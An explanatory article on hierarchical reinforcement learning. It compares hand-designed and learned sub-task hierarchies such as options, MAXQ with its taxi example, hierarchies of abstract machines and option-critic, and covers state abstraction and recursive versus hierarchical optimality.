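# Hand-designed and learned task hierarchies in hierarchical reinforcement learning

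## What a task hierarchy is, and which parts a designer can fix

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts, such as a robot's controller or a player in a video game) learns a long task through shorter ones. One policy chooses which sub-task to attempt next, and other policies carry the sub-tasks out. In most early systems, a person defined the sub-tasks before training began. In many later ones, the agent finds some or all of them itself. Whether sub-tasks are designed or learned affects how well the agent can eventually perform, whether its skills are useful in a new task, and whether a person can follow what it is doing. The difference is easy to misjudge because a hierarchy has several separable parts, and a designer may fix one while leaving another to be learned.

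### Learning one step at a time

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward, from which it learns. The environment then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. This setup is called a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A primitive action is one that the environment accepts directly and that lasts a single step. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

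*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses a small taxi task to explain a method for writing hierarchies. A taxi moves on a 5-by-5 grid with some walls. Four squares are marked R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of the four. If the destination is the square where the passenger is waiting, the taxi must still pick up the passenger and put them down. The state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's location (a marked square or inside the taxi) and the destination, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. There are six primitive actions: North, South, East, West, Pickup and Putdown. Each action brings a reward of −1, a successful delivery brings a further +20 and ends the episode, and an illegal pickup or putdown attempt brings −10. Driving into a wall leaves the taxi where it was and still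 brings −1.

Suppose the taxi stands one square from R, where a passenger is waiting to go to B. The best policy takes one move to reach R, one Pickup, seven moves to B and one Putdown. That is ten actions at −1 each, plus 20, for a total of 10. Published scores for this task are not always comparable. The version in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of test environments, gives the −1 only on steps that bring no other reward, so the same trip scores 11 there.

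The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy, so the state just described has a value of 10 under the best policy. In tasks with no natural end, this total could grow without limit. Researchers therefore multiply a reward *k* steps later by γ to the power *k*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

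The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\bigl[R(s'\mid s,\pi(s))+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

Here π(s) is the action that policy π chooses in state s, P is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and R is the reward for that transition. The value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Most learning algorithms adjust their estimates to better satisfy an equation of this kind. Q-learning, probably the best known, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state (3,000 numbers in the taxi task). After every step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

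A flat policy chooses a primitive action at every step and has no sub-tasks. It learns slowly when a reward is many steps away, because the reward first changes the estimate for the step just before it, and changes the estimate for the step before that only on a later visit. As Dietterich points out, the length of the path from start to goal therefore determines how much learning is needed, and in large problems these paths are very long.

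### Actions that last several steps

An option packages a stretch of behaviour so that the agent can choose it much as it would choose one action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it by three parts, written ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set: the states in which the agent may start the option.
- π, the option's policy: how the agent acts while the option is running.
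- β, the termination condition: for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is opening a door. The agent can start this option only when there is a door in front of it. It then reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. In the taxi task, driving to R could be an option that starts from any other square, follows a shortest route and ends on arrival. A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that always ends after one step, so one list can include both primitive actions and longer options.

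Options usually run by call-and-return. A high-level policy, μ, picks an option that is available in the current state. That option's policy then picks every primitive action until the option ends, and μ picks again. While an option runs, the agent's actions depend on both the environment's state and the active option. For example, an agent picking up a cup and an agent putting one down can pass through the same state and act differently there.

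Since options take varying amounts of time, μ faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which a chosen action may last N steps and N may itself be a matter of chance. The transition probability becomes a joint one, P(s′, N | s, o): the probability that option o, started in s, ends in s′ after N steps. The reward becomes the whole discounted sum that the agent collects on the way, with expected value R̄(s, o). For a policy μ that picks option μ(s) in state s, the Bellman equation is now

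$$V^{\mu}(s)=\bar R(s,\mu(s))+\sum_{s',N}P(s',N\mid s,\mu(s))\,\gamma^{N}\,V^{\mu}(s')$$

and the value of choosing option o and then choosing as well as possible ever after is

$$Q^{*}(s,o)=\bar R(s,o)+\sum_{s',N}P(s',N\mid s,o)\,\gamma^{N}\max_{o'}Q^{*}(s',o')$$

The factor γ to the power N discounts the value of an option's final state over the N steps the option takes. When γ is 0.9, a ten-step option that ends in a state worth 1 contributes about 0.35, the same as ten single steps to that state. Grouping steps into an option therefore does not reduce the discount for delay.

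Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with any fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, provided each option runs to its end (call-and-return execution). The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result allows the use of learning and planning methods with known guarantees, such as a form of Q-learning that updates once per completed option. These methods converge to the best policy that the given options allow, which may be worse than the best flat policy. If the agent can drop an option partway because a better one has come up, as Sutton and colleagues recommend, the semi-Markov description no longer applies without changes.

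A grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways shows how longer steps can speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues wrote two options by hand for each room, one for each way out, and supplied accurate predictions of where each would end. They then ran a planning method that starts with only the goal's value and sweeps over all the cells, applying the Bellman equation at each. With primitive actions, correct values spread by one cell per sweep, so after two sweeps most cells still had a value of zero. With the hallway options, every cell had an accurate value by then. They acknowledge that the goal they chose suits the method because it lay in a hallway, where some of the options end.

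### Who supplies what

Planning researchers used task hierarchies before reinforcement learning did. In the early 1970s they stored useful sequences of actions as macro-actions, which a planner could treat as single steps. Later planners used a library of ways to break large activities into smaller ones. According to Parr and Russell (1998), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, these planners could produce plans of tens of thousands of steps, where flat planners managed tens. In reinforcement learning, Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, built a hierarchy of Q-learners for a maze, in which modules called managers set tasks for the modules below. Parr and Russell later contributed partly written programs whose gaps the agent fills by learning. Options followed in 1999 and Dietterich's MAXQ in 2000. Dietterich required the programmer to supply the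 structure but hoped that later research would automate most of that work, as had happened with belief networks, probabilistic models whose structure experts first drew by hand and algorithms later learned from data. Much of the field has since moved toward learning the structure. An influential example is Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), *The Option-Critic Architecture*, in which the agent learns its options from the task's reward.

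A task hierarchy is the set of sub-tasks together with the record of which may call which. For the taxi, the whole task may call Get and Put. Get may call Navigate and the Pickup action, Put may call Navigate and Putdown, and Navigate may use only the four moves. Within any such hierarchy four things can each be designer-fixed (a person supplies them before training and learning does not change them) or left to the agent:

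- the list of sub-tasks
- the condition that ends each one
- the policy inside each one
- the choice among them

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Pateria, Subagdja and colleagues (2023), uses a longer general definition of a sub-task, adding a condition for starting it and a reward or goal for training it. A designer who fixes where a sub-task ends has usually settled much of these two parts as well.

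| Approach | List of sub-tasks | Condition that ends each | Policy inside each | Choice among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early options work of Sutton and colleagues | Designer | Designer | Designer | Learned or planned |
| Hierarchies of abstract machines, from Parr and Russell | Designer | Designer | Designer, with gaps that learning fills | Learned at the gaps |
| MAXQ, from Dietterich | Designer | Designer | Learned | Learned, within the calls the designer permits |
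| Option-critic, from Bacon and colleagues | Designer sets only the number | Learned | Learned | Learned |
| Goal-conditioned hierarchies | Designer usually sets what can count as a goal | Usually designer: goal reached, or a step limit | Learned | Learned, as a choice of goal |
| Planner hybrids | Designer, as named steps | Usually designer, through the written effects of each step | Usually learned | Planner computes it from written rules |

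The definition of an option does not require a hand-written policy. Sutton and colleagues hand-wrote the policies for their rooms example, and in the same paper they propose giving an option a subgoal so that learning can improve its policy. Hand-writing policies was early practice, although a complete policy for a real-world sub-task can be hard to program. Dietterich's MAXQ learns the sub-task policies, but the designer must state when each sub-task is over and, if it can end in several ways, guess how desirable each ending is. MAXQ uses that guess as a pseudo-reward, an extra reward used only to train the sub-task.

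Parr and Russell's machines fall between these two. A machine is a small program with four kinds of internal state: one performs an action, one calls another machine, one stops and hands control back, and one is a choice, where the program leaves the next step open. The agent learns only at the choices. Parr and Russell tested this in a maze of about 3,600 states with obstacles in its corridors. The program already contained the advice to pick a direction and keep going to the next junction, but the agent had to learn whether to back away from an obstacle or follow the wall around it. The agent with the program needed 270,000 iterations to reach a level that flat Q-learning reached after 9,000,000. Parr and Russell say that the speed-up reflects the knowledge they put in, so the comparison measures how much good advice helped on one problem and is little evidence of how hierarchy performs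 with poor advice or none.

In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, one low-level policy takes a target as part of its input, and the high-level policy issues targets instead of choosing from a list of subtasks. The designer still has to decide what a target can be. Dayan and Hinton divided their maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters, and gave the managers in the middle levels five commands: go north, south, east or west, or search here. A manager rewards the module below for obeying, even when the command was a mistake, so the lower levels can learn to carry out commands before the agent has ever reached the goal. On a 32-by-32 maze this was slower than flat Q-learning at first and later much faster, though Dayan and Hinton warn that they had made little effort to tune either system. The Gradient's introductory article *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* describes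 two neural-network successors that define targets differently. In HIRO a target is a state of the environment. In FeUdal Networks it is a direction in an internal representation that the agent learns, which leaves the designer much less to decide.

Planner hybrids use a symbolic planner to make the top-level choice. The planner is a program that searches for a sequence of named steps, using written rules about when each step applies and what it changes. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that such a system may have no learned high-level policy.

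### What hierarchy is supposed to buy

An agent with primitive actions can already express an optimal policy, so a hierarchy adds no behaviour that a flat agent could not in principle reach. A hierarchy can only help the agent find good behaviour sooner or reuse it, or make that behaviour easier to understand. Klissarov and colleagues name five benefits, each of which needs testing.

Hierarchy is said to help exploration because an agent that commits to an option for many steps gets further than one that reconsiders at every step, and searches a smaller space of plans. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions produced a result, is said to be easier with a handful of options than with hundreds of primitive actions. Transfer means using a skill learned for one task in another, as Navigate is used for both Get and Put in the taxi task. In planning, a prediction of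 where an option ends covers many steps, so a plan of a given length needs fewer predictions and accumulates less error. Hierarchy is also said to make behavior easier to interpret, because a person can follow "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" more easily than a record of the forces at a robot's joints.

Each of these can fail. The same survey cites work in which a badly matched set of options made exploration worse, and warns that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. The extra data and computation are worthwhile only if the agent then uses the sub-tasks often enough. Sutton and colleagues report a similar problem in planning, where extra options can slow the calculation if the initial value estimates are too optimistic.

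The evidence is also uneven across the five benefits. Pateria and colleagues cite empirical studies that trace the performance gains mainly to better exploration, so credit assignment has less support than its place in the usual list suggests. Klissarov and colleagues mark which benefits each of fifteen families of discovery methods targets, with columns for exploration, credit assignment and transfer but none for planning or interpretability. In their opening argument, they illustrate interpretability with the robot on the stairs but don't measure how much better an observer understands the robot.

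## How a programmer writes a hierarchy: the MAXQ method

Dietterich likens a MAXQ hierarchy to a computer program. The programmer designs the modules and decides which other modules each one may call, and the agent learns how to carry out each module. The steps below show how much the designer has to know before training starts and how that knowledge helps the agent.

### What the programmer supplies

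For each sub-task *i*, the programmer supplies three things:

- A termination predicate, T_i, which is a test that is either true or false in every state. The sub-task can run only while the test is false, and it ends as soon as the test comes out true.
- A set of children, A_i: the primitive actions and other sub-tasks that the policy for *i* may choose from.
- A pseudo-reward, R̃_i, which is a number for each state where the sub-task can end.

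The task graph has an arrow from each sub-task to each of its children. It may contain no loops, so a sub-task can never call itself, even through others. For the taxi, the programmer writes:

| Sub-task | Ends when | May call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The taxi has delivered the passenger | Get, Put |
| Get | The passenger is in the taxi | Navigate (to the passenger's square), Pickup |
| Put | The passenger is out of the taxi | Navigate (to the destination), Putdown |
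| Navigate(*t*) | The taxi is on square *t* | North, South, East, West |

Navigate takes a parameter, *t*, which stands for one of the four marked squares. It counts as four sub-tasks because the agent must learn a route to each square. A parameter with hundreds of values would mean hundreds of sub-tasks to learn and give the parent hundreds of children to choose between.

The graph does not specify the order in which a task's children run. In the taxi task, the termination predicates determine the order, because Get can run only while the passenger is outside the taxi and Put only while the passenger is inside. Root therefore has only one child to choose at any time, so the programmer fixes Root's policy completely by defining when Get and Put end.

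All the taxi's sub-tasks end in success, so every pseudo-reward is 0. Pseudo-rewards matter when a sub-task can also end in failure. Another of Dietterich's test problems, which he took from Leslie Kaelbling, is a 10-by-10 grid with 12 landmarks that the agent uses to find its way to a goal. The sub-task of going to a landmark ends when the agent arrives or strays too far from the area around that landmark. The programmer marks only arrival as a goal. In his experiments, Dietterich gave goal endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all other endings a fixed penalty, such as −100, large enough that ending in a goal state was always better.

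These conditions are easy to get wrong. Suppose two rooms are joined by two doors, and a robot has to reach a goal in the right-hand room. The programmer writes a sub-task for the left-hand room that ends when the robot leaves it, and one for the right-hand room that ends successfully when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares in the right-hand room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot learns to walk back out. The left-hand sub-task then sends it in again, and the robot loops forever. This bug is easily fixed by counting only the goal as success, but Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

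While the agent acts, it keeps a stack of the sub-tasks in progress, for example Root, Get and Navigate(R). After every primitive action, it checks each sub-task's termination predicate. If a sub-task has ended, any sub-tasks running under it also stop, and control returns to the sub-task that called it.

### Splitting the value of a state

MAXQ is named for the way it breaks up the value function. V(i, s) is the reward the agent can expect to collect between starting sub-task *i* in state *s* and the end of *i*, if it follows its current policies.

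Suppose the policy for *i* chooses child *a*, which runs for N steps and ends in state s′. The reward up to that point is just what *a* earns by itself, V(a, s). After that, the agent is still inside *i*, now in state s′, and can expect a further V(i, s′), discounted by γ to the power N. Averaging over the possible endings gives

$$V(i,s)=V(a,s)+\sum_{s',N}P_i(s',N\mid s,a)\,\gamma^{N}\,V(i,s')$$

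This is the Bellman equation for a semi-Markov decision process, with the child's own value in the place of the reward. Dietterich calls the second term the completion function and writes it C(i, s, a). It is the reward still to come within sub-task *i* once *a* has finished. If Q(i, s, a) is the value, within *i*, of calling *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards, then

$$Q(i,s,a)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a)$$

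When *a* is itself a sub-task, V(a, s) equals Q(a, s, b), where *b* is the child that the policy for *a* chooses. The same equation then splits V(a, s) again, and so on down to a primitive action, whose value is its expected immediate reward. The agent therefore needs to store only the expected reward of each primitive action and C for each sub-task and child. Dietterich proves that these numbers can exactly represent the value of any policy the hierarchy allows.

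The earlier taxi example, where the taxi is one square from R and a passenger at R wants to go to B, has a value of 10. The best policy calls Get from Root, Navigate(R) from Get, and North from Navigate(R). The four stored numbers on that path are:

- V(North, s) = −1, the cost of one move.
- C(Navigate(R), s, North) = 0, because the move brings the taxi to R and Navigate(R) is over.
- C(Get, s, Navigate(R)) = −1, because Get still needs a Pickup.
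- C(Root, s, Get) = 12, because the rest of the trip takes seven moves and a Putdown, at −1 each, and then earns 20.

Working upwards, Navigate(R) is worth −1 + 0 = −1, Get is worth −1 − 1 = −2, and Root is worth −2 + 12 = 10. In one line:

$$V(\mathrm{Root},s)=-1+0-1+12=10$$

The same rule gives the 12. Once the passenger is aboard, Root calls Put, Put calls Navigate(B), and Navigate(B) makes its first move. The reward is −1 for that move, −6 for the other six moves together, −1 + 20 = 19 for the Putdown, and 0 for the rest of Root after Put finishes. The sum is −1 − 6 + 19 + 0 = 12.

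### Learning the numbers

The simplest learning algorithm, MAXQ-0, applies when all pseudo-rewards are zero. It is a recursive procedure that starts from Root. Given a node *i* of the graph and a state *s*, it works as follows.

1. If *i* is a primitive action, the agent carries it out, receives reward *r*, and moves V(i, s) a fraction α of the way towards *r*. The procedure returns 1, for one time step.
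2. If *i* is a sub-task, the agent checks its termination predicate. If the sub-task is over, the procedure returns the total number of steps taken inside it.
3. Otherwise the agent chooses a child *a*, usually the one that looks best but sometimes another, for the sake of exploration.
4. The procedure runs on *a*, which ends in some state s′ after N steps.
5. The agent updates the completion value, and goes back to step 2 from state s′:

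$$C(i,s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a)+\alpha\,\gamma^{N}\,V(i,s')$$

The agent computes V(i, s′) for a sub-task i when needed instead of storing it. The value is the largest V(a′, s′) + C(i, s′, a′) over the children a′ of i, so finding it means searching every path from i down to the primitive actions. If i has already ended in s′, the value is 0. Suppose Navigate(R) has just brought the taxi to R, so that Get needs only the Pickup and V(Get, s′) is −1. With no discounting, a learning rate α of 0.25 and a starting value of 0, C(Get, s, Navigate(R)) becomes −0.25 after one visit and about −0.44 after two, approaching −1 with further visits.

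All levels learn at once, so Root's estimates are unreliable until Navigate has been learned well. Dietterich proves that learning still converges if the agent keeps trying every action, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent breaks ties between equally good actions in a fixed order. The resulting policy is recursively optimal, meaning that each sub-task is solved as well as possible given its children's policies. This policy can be worse than the best one the hierarchy allows.

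Dietterich speeds up learning at the higher levels by having the agent update the parent's completion value for every state a child passes through, so one drive across the grid gives many updates. This works because a child that ends in s′ would also have ended there from any of those states.

The full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, keeps two completion functions for each sub-task, one that includes the pseudo-reward and one that leaves it out. The agent uses the first to choose actions inside the sub-task and the second to estimate, for the parent, how much real reward the sub-task will bring. If the agent simply added a pseudo-reward of −100 to the real rewards, the penalty would spread into the estimates of every parent, and the agent would be solving a different problem from the one it was set.

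### Ignoring the passenger

If every number depends on the full state, MAXQ stores 14,000 numbers for the taxi, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning. More than half of the 14,000 belong to Navigate, which has four actions, four possible targets and 500 states.

Most of these values are duplicates, because the best way to drive to R does not depend on where the passenger is or wants to go. Navigate needs to distinguish only the taxi's 25 possible squares, not all 500 states, so its 8,000 values reduce to 4 × 4 × 25 = 400. This is called state abstraction, and Dietterich regards the opportunity for it as perhaps the most important reason to use a hierarchy.

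To check whether a sub-task can safely ignore part of the state, the programmer splits the state into a part *x* that the sub-task uses and a part *y* that it ignores. For Navigate, *x* is the taxi's square, and *y* is the passenger's location and destination. The agent can drop *y* if two conditions hold. First, for every primitive action below the sub-task, the next *x* and the reward depend only on the current *x* and the action. Second, the termination predicates and pseudo-rewards below the sub-task depend only on *x*. Changes in *x* may still affect *y*. The programmer needs to know only which variables affect which, not the exact probabilities.

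Higher in the graph, the savings have a different source. Wherever Get starts, it ends with the taxi at the passenger's original square, so the reward still to come after Get depends only on that square and the destination. Root therefore needs 4 × 4 = 16 values for Get instead of 500. Dietterich calls such actions "funnel" actions. The saving disappears when future rewards are discounted, because the discount depends on how long Get took, which depends on where the taxi started. Root needs no completion values for Put, because the whole task ends when Put does.

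| Values stored for the taxi task | Full state everywhere | With state abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the six primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Completion values in Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completion values in Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values in Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

A flat learner cannot save memory in this way, because the value of the whole trip depends on the taxi's square, the passenger's location and the destination. In the sum −1 + 0 − 1 + 12, however, no single term needs the full state. The first term is a constant, the second depends on the taxi's square and the target, the third on the passenger's square, and the fourth on the passenger's square and the destination.

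The savings also speed up learning. On the landmark grid, MAXQ-Q took much longer than flat Q-learning to converge when it used the full state, but was roughly three times as fast with state abstraction. The methods ranked in the same order on a noisy version of the taxi task. On these two problems, at least, dividing the task into sub-tasks sped up convergence only when it also let the agent ignore parts of the state.

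### Who gets the blame for an empty tank

Dietterich adds a fuel tank to the taxi to show where this fails. Each move uses one unit of fuel. If the tank is empty before the passenger arrives, the agent receives a reward of −20 and the trip ends. The programmer adds a sub-task, Refuel, which Root may call. Refuel uses Navigate to reach a filling station and then fills the tank with a new primitive action, Fillup.

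It seems obvious that Navigate should ignore the fuel gauge. If there is enough fuel to reach the target, the best route is the same whatever the gauge reads, and if there isn't, nothing the agent does inside Navigate can add more. This assumes that every move uses the same amount of fuel. If one road were short but steep, the best route might depend on the gauge. Root should track the fuel and decide when to call Refuel.

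But the −20 arrives during a move, inside Navigate. The same move from the same square towards the same target usually gives a reward of −1 and occasionally the −20 as well. If Navigate's table leaves out the fuel level, it can't be used to predict which will happen, and the condition for safe abstraction fails. The alternative is to make every value in the hierarchy depend on the fuel level. With ten fuel levels, Navigate's 400 values would become 4,000.

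Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to split the reward itself:

$$R(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_i R(i,s'\mid s,a)$$

Here R(i, …) is the part of the reward assigned to sub-task *i*. Each move keeps its reward of −1, and Root receives the −20 penalty. Navigate goes back to learning the shortest routes, and Root, whose state includes the fuel level, learns when a trip is too risky.

Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem. He expects designers to find the split easy in most domains and reports that it was straightforward in every problem he had studied, though those were small and he understood them well. He leaves automating the split to future research. The designer therefore specifies when each sub-task ends, what it may call, how good each ending is, what it can ignore and which rewards belong to it.

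### Full policies and partial programs

A programmer can instead write a hierarchy using hand-written options, as in the rooms example of Sutton and colleagues. For the taxi, the programmer would specify a move for every square and every target, and the agent would learn only when to use each route. Such a policy works from the first step of training, but its quality depends on the programmer. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A MAXQ sub-task that ends when the door is open leaves the agent free to learn how to open such a door.

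A full policy can stop after a set amount of effort, such as five steps, but a MAXQ sub-task ends only when the environment reaches a certain kind of state. To make a sub-task stop after five steps, the programmer must add a counter to the state.

In Parr and Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines, the programmer can write as much or as little as they know, from a machine that imposes no constraint to one that is a complete solution. For example, a one-line machine that keeps choosing between right and down rules out every policy that ever goes up or left. *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2018) looks for ways to build the machines without a programmer. It defines each machine by five parts: a finite set of machine states, the inputs (the states of the environment), the outputs, a rule that gives the output in each machine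 state, and a rule that gives the next machine state from the current one and the state of the environment.

Parr and Russell's program for their maze had three levels. At each intersection, the top level chose one of four directions. The level below steered along the hallway and, at an obstacle, chose among two ways of backing off and two of following the wall. The lowest level turned these into primitive moves. Following the wall is quick but leaves the agent stuck at some obstacles, while backing off gets past any obstacle in the maze but can waste time.

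Learning takes place on pairs [s, m], where *s* is the state of the environment and *m* the state of the program. At most pairs the program fixes what happens next, so only the choice points matter. Suppose the agent made choice *a* at [s, m] and reaches its next choice point, [s′, m′], N steps later, having collected discounted reward *r* on the way. It then updates

$$Q([s,m],a)\leftarrow Q([s,m],a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma^{N}\max_{a'}Q([s',m'],a')-Q([s,m],a)\bigr]$$

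Parr and Russell prove that this converges to the best policy the program allows. Planning is also faster on the smaller problem when the agent knows the environment's probabilities. A standard planning method took 4,544 seconds on the original maze and 185 on the reduced one, plus 866 for the reduction itself, which used code they describe as poorly optimised.

Dietterich rewrote Parr and Russell's program in MAXQ, which allows an unusually direct comparison. He could not reproduce it exactly. One of their machines took a step back and then five steps sideways, while his version had to aim for a position at least one square back and three across. He also had to choose more carefully when sub-tasks end. If the sub-task for leaving a hallway ended at any intersection, the agent would learn to step back into the intersection it had just left, since that is the easiest ending to reach. Parr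 and Russell's learner does not have this problem, because it values each choice by its effect on the whole journey, and going back does not help.

The best way to leave a room may depend on where the goal is, so a learner that takes the whole journey into account when valuing each choice needs the goal's location even while it is only leaving a room. As a result, it generally cannot ignore parts of the state inside a sub-task or reuse one solution everywhere. MAXQ accepts a weaker guarantee so that it can do both.

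MAXQ needed more memory than the other methods on this maze because every part of the state was relevant. It had to store 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for flat Q-learning and, by Parr's count, only 4,300 for Parr and Russell's method. MAXQ-Q still converged about ten times faster than flat Q-learning, so the advice in a hierarchy can speed up learning even without state abstraction. But that result depended on carefully chosen starting values for C, and performance was quite sensitive to them.

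### Why the designer supplies the structure

Dietterich expected some readers to be disappointed that MAXQ cannot learn the hierarchy itself. He defended the method by comparing it to the history of belief networks, where researchers found ways to learn the probabilities from data while people still drew the graph, before they found ways to learn the graph. In MAXQ, similarly, the programmer designs the hierarchy and the agent learns the values. He thought this would already be a practical tool for large problems, and that working with hand-written hierarchies would teach researchers how hierarchical learning behaves.

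The paper itself partly fulfilled the second hope, since its rules for safe state abstraction also describe a good sub-task. Dietterich suggests that a program could search for regions where the value function has the same shape apart from a constant, since one sub-task could serve them all. It could also look for regions where part of the state stops mattering, or for bottlenecks that every route must pass through. He expected the hardest sub-tasks to discover to be ones like the landmarks on Kaelbling's grid, which nothing in the environment marks out. A person chose them to make the problem smaller, accepting some loss of performance.

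The analogy is weaker here because a researcher can judge a belief network by how well it predicts recorded data. There is no equally obvious test for a hierarchy, whose value depends on what the agent will have to do with it. Twenty-five years after Dietterich's paper, Klissarov and colleagues still say it is unclear what makes a temporal structure good.

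## Which policies a fixed hierarchy rules out

A hierarchy limits the agent in two ways. Inside a sub-task, the agent can use only the children on the programmer's list, so a taxi running Navigate cannot try a Pickup. A parent also regains control only when a child ends, so every policy has to pass through states where children end. Both limits spare the agent a lot of useless search, and both can exclude the best policy. Dietterich compares policies by three standards:

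- An optimal policy earns the highest expected reward of all policies, including flat ones.
- A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest expected reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- A recursively optimal policy solves each sub-task as well as possible given its children's policies, without regard to what comes after the sub-task.

A hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than an optimal one, and a recursively optimal policy can be worse than both. Parr and Russell's method finds a hierarchically optimal policy, as does Q-learning over a fixed set of options. MAXQ is designed to find only a recursively optimal one.

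### Two doors with different values

Dietterich shows the gap with the two-room maze described earlier, in which a robot starts in the left room and must reach a goal in the right room. In this version, the robot can move only North, South or East, and each move earns a reward of −1. The programmer defines a sub-task called Exit, which ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door, and one called GotoGoal, which covers the rest of the trip. Leaving by either door earns a pseudo-reward of 0. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one, so the robot's position is worth −2 after it leaves by the upper door and −6 after it leaves by the lower.

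Suppose, for illustration, that the robot stands two steps from the lower door and four from the upper. Exit's best policy is to take the lower door, because that ends the sub-task sooner. The whole trip then takes 2 + 6 = 8 steps, while the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6. The hierarchy allows the six-step trip because Exit can use all three moves, so the hierarchically optimal policy is fully optimal here. The two extra steps come entirely from solving Exit in isolation.

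The programmer can fix this by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. The total is then −4 − 2 = −6 for the upper door and −2 − 6 = −8 for the lower, so Exit takes the upper door. Only the difference between the pseudo-rewards matters here, so 0 and −4 would work equally well. But the correct numbers are the values of the doors under the best policy for the whole task, which the agent is supposed to learn. They also change with the task. If the goal moves to the bottom of the right-hand room, the lower door becomes the better one. With both pseudo-rewards at 0, Exit has a single policy that works tolerably for either goal but does not depend on where the goal is.

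A programmer can also guess the pseudo-rewards and then correct them. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that solves the sub-tasks, computes the value of each door under the resulting policy, uses those values as the new pseudo-rewards and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the hierarchy many times can take as long as solving the flat problem once.

Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (1998), in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, worked out how much a wrong guess can cost. They divide the states into regions, such as rooms, and use macro-actions, which are policies that run until the agent leaves the region. If each region has a macro-action that is the best response to guesses within ε of the exits' true values, and every macro-action takes at least τ steps, then the loss in value is at most

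$$\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma^{\tau}}$$

With γ = 0.9 and guesses within 1 of the truth, this limit is 18 when τ is 1 and about 2.9 when τ is 5. Errors in the guesses matter less when sub-tasks are longer, because the agent relies on a guess less often.

If the designer knows only a range for the exit values, the agent can prepare a policy for every combination of guesses on a grid. With a range of 20 and a spacing of 1, a room with two doors needs up to 400 policies and a room with three doors up to 8,000. The agent needs far fewer policies when it can be certain which door it will leave by. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that using only one policy per door then does not reduce the reward the agent can achieve. In Dietterich's maze, the programmer would replace Exit with two sub-tasks, one for each door, and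 Root would choose between them by comparing −6 with −8.

When a robot's moves can go wrong, one policy per door may not be enough. Hauskrecht and colleagues point out that a robot that slips towards one door will still head back to the other if its current policy aims for that one. If both doors are equally good, the robot needs a third policy that takes it to the nearer door.

The looping robot described earlier shows how bad a recursively optimal policy can be. That robot can also move West, and walking back out of the right-hand room counts as success in the sub-task for that room. Each sub-task's policy is optimal by its own criterion, yet the robot loops forever and loses 1 reward with every move. The same hierarchy contains a policy that takes the robot straight to the goal, which a learner aiming for hierarchical optimality would prefer.

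### Keeping the primitive actions

If the high-level policy can choose primitive actions as well as options, the best policy over this larger set of choices is guaranteed to be as good as the best flat policy, and Q-learning over the set converges to it. However, the agent has more choices to evaluate, and the guarantee does not limit how long learning takes.

Hauskrecht and colleagues measured how macro-actions affect planning, where the agent already knows the environment's probabilities. Their maze had 121 cells in 11 rooms, and the agent had to reach a goal with the lowest penalty. They compared planners that used primitive actions only, both primitive actions and macro-actions, and macro-actions only. The last planner had to consider only the cells on the borders between rooms. A sweep over the states took 0.045 seconds with primitive actions, 0.12 seconds with both and 0.019 seconds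 with macro-actions alone.

Adding macro-actions saved time overall when the initial values were too pessimistic, because one macro-action can carry a good value across a whole room. When the initial values were too optimistic, planning with both macro-actions and primitive actions was slower than planning with primitive actions alone. Each Bellman update takes the maximum over the available actions, so an extra action can keep an overestimate high but can never lower it.

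Planning with macro-actions alone was fast but produced somewhat worse policies. In a further test with 25 randomly chosen goals, Hauskrecht and colleagues allowed primitive actions only in the room whose goal had changed and macro-actions everywhere else. The average cost of the resulting policies was about 1% above the optimum in a 36-cell maze, 14% above in a 66-cell maze and 8% above in the 121-cell maze.

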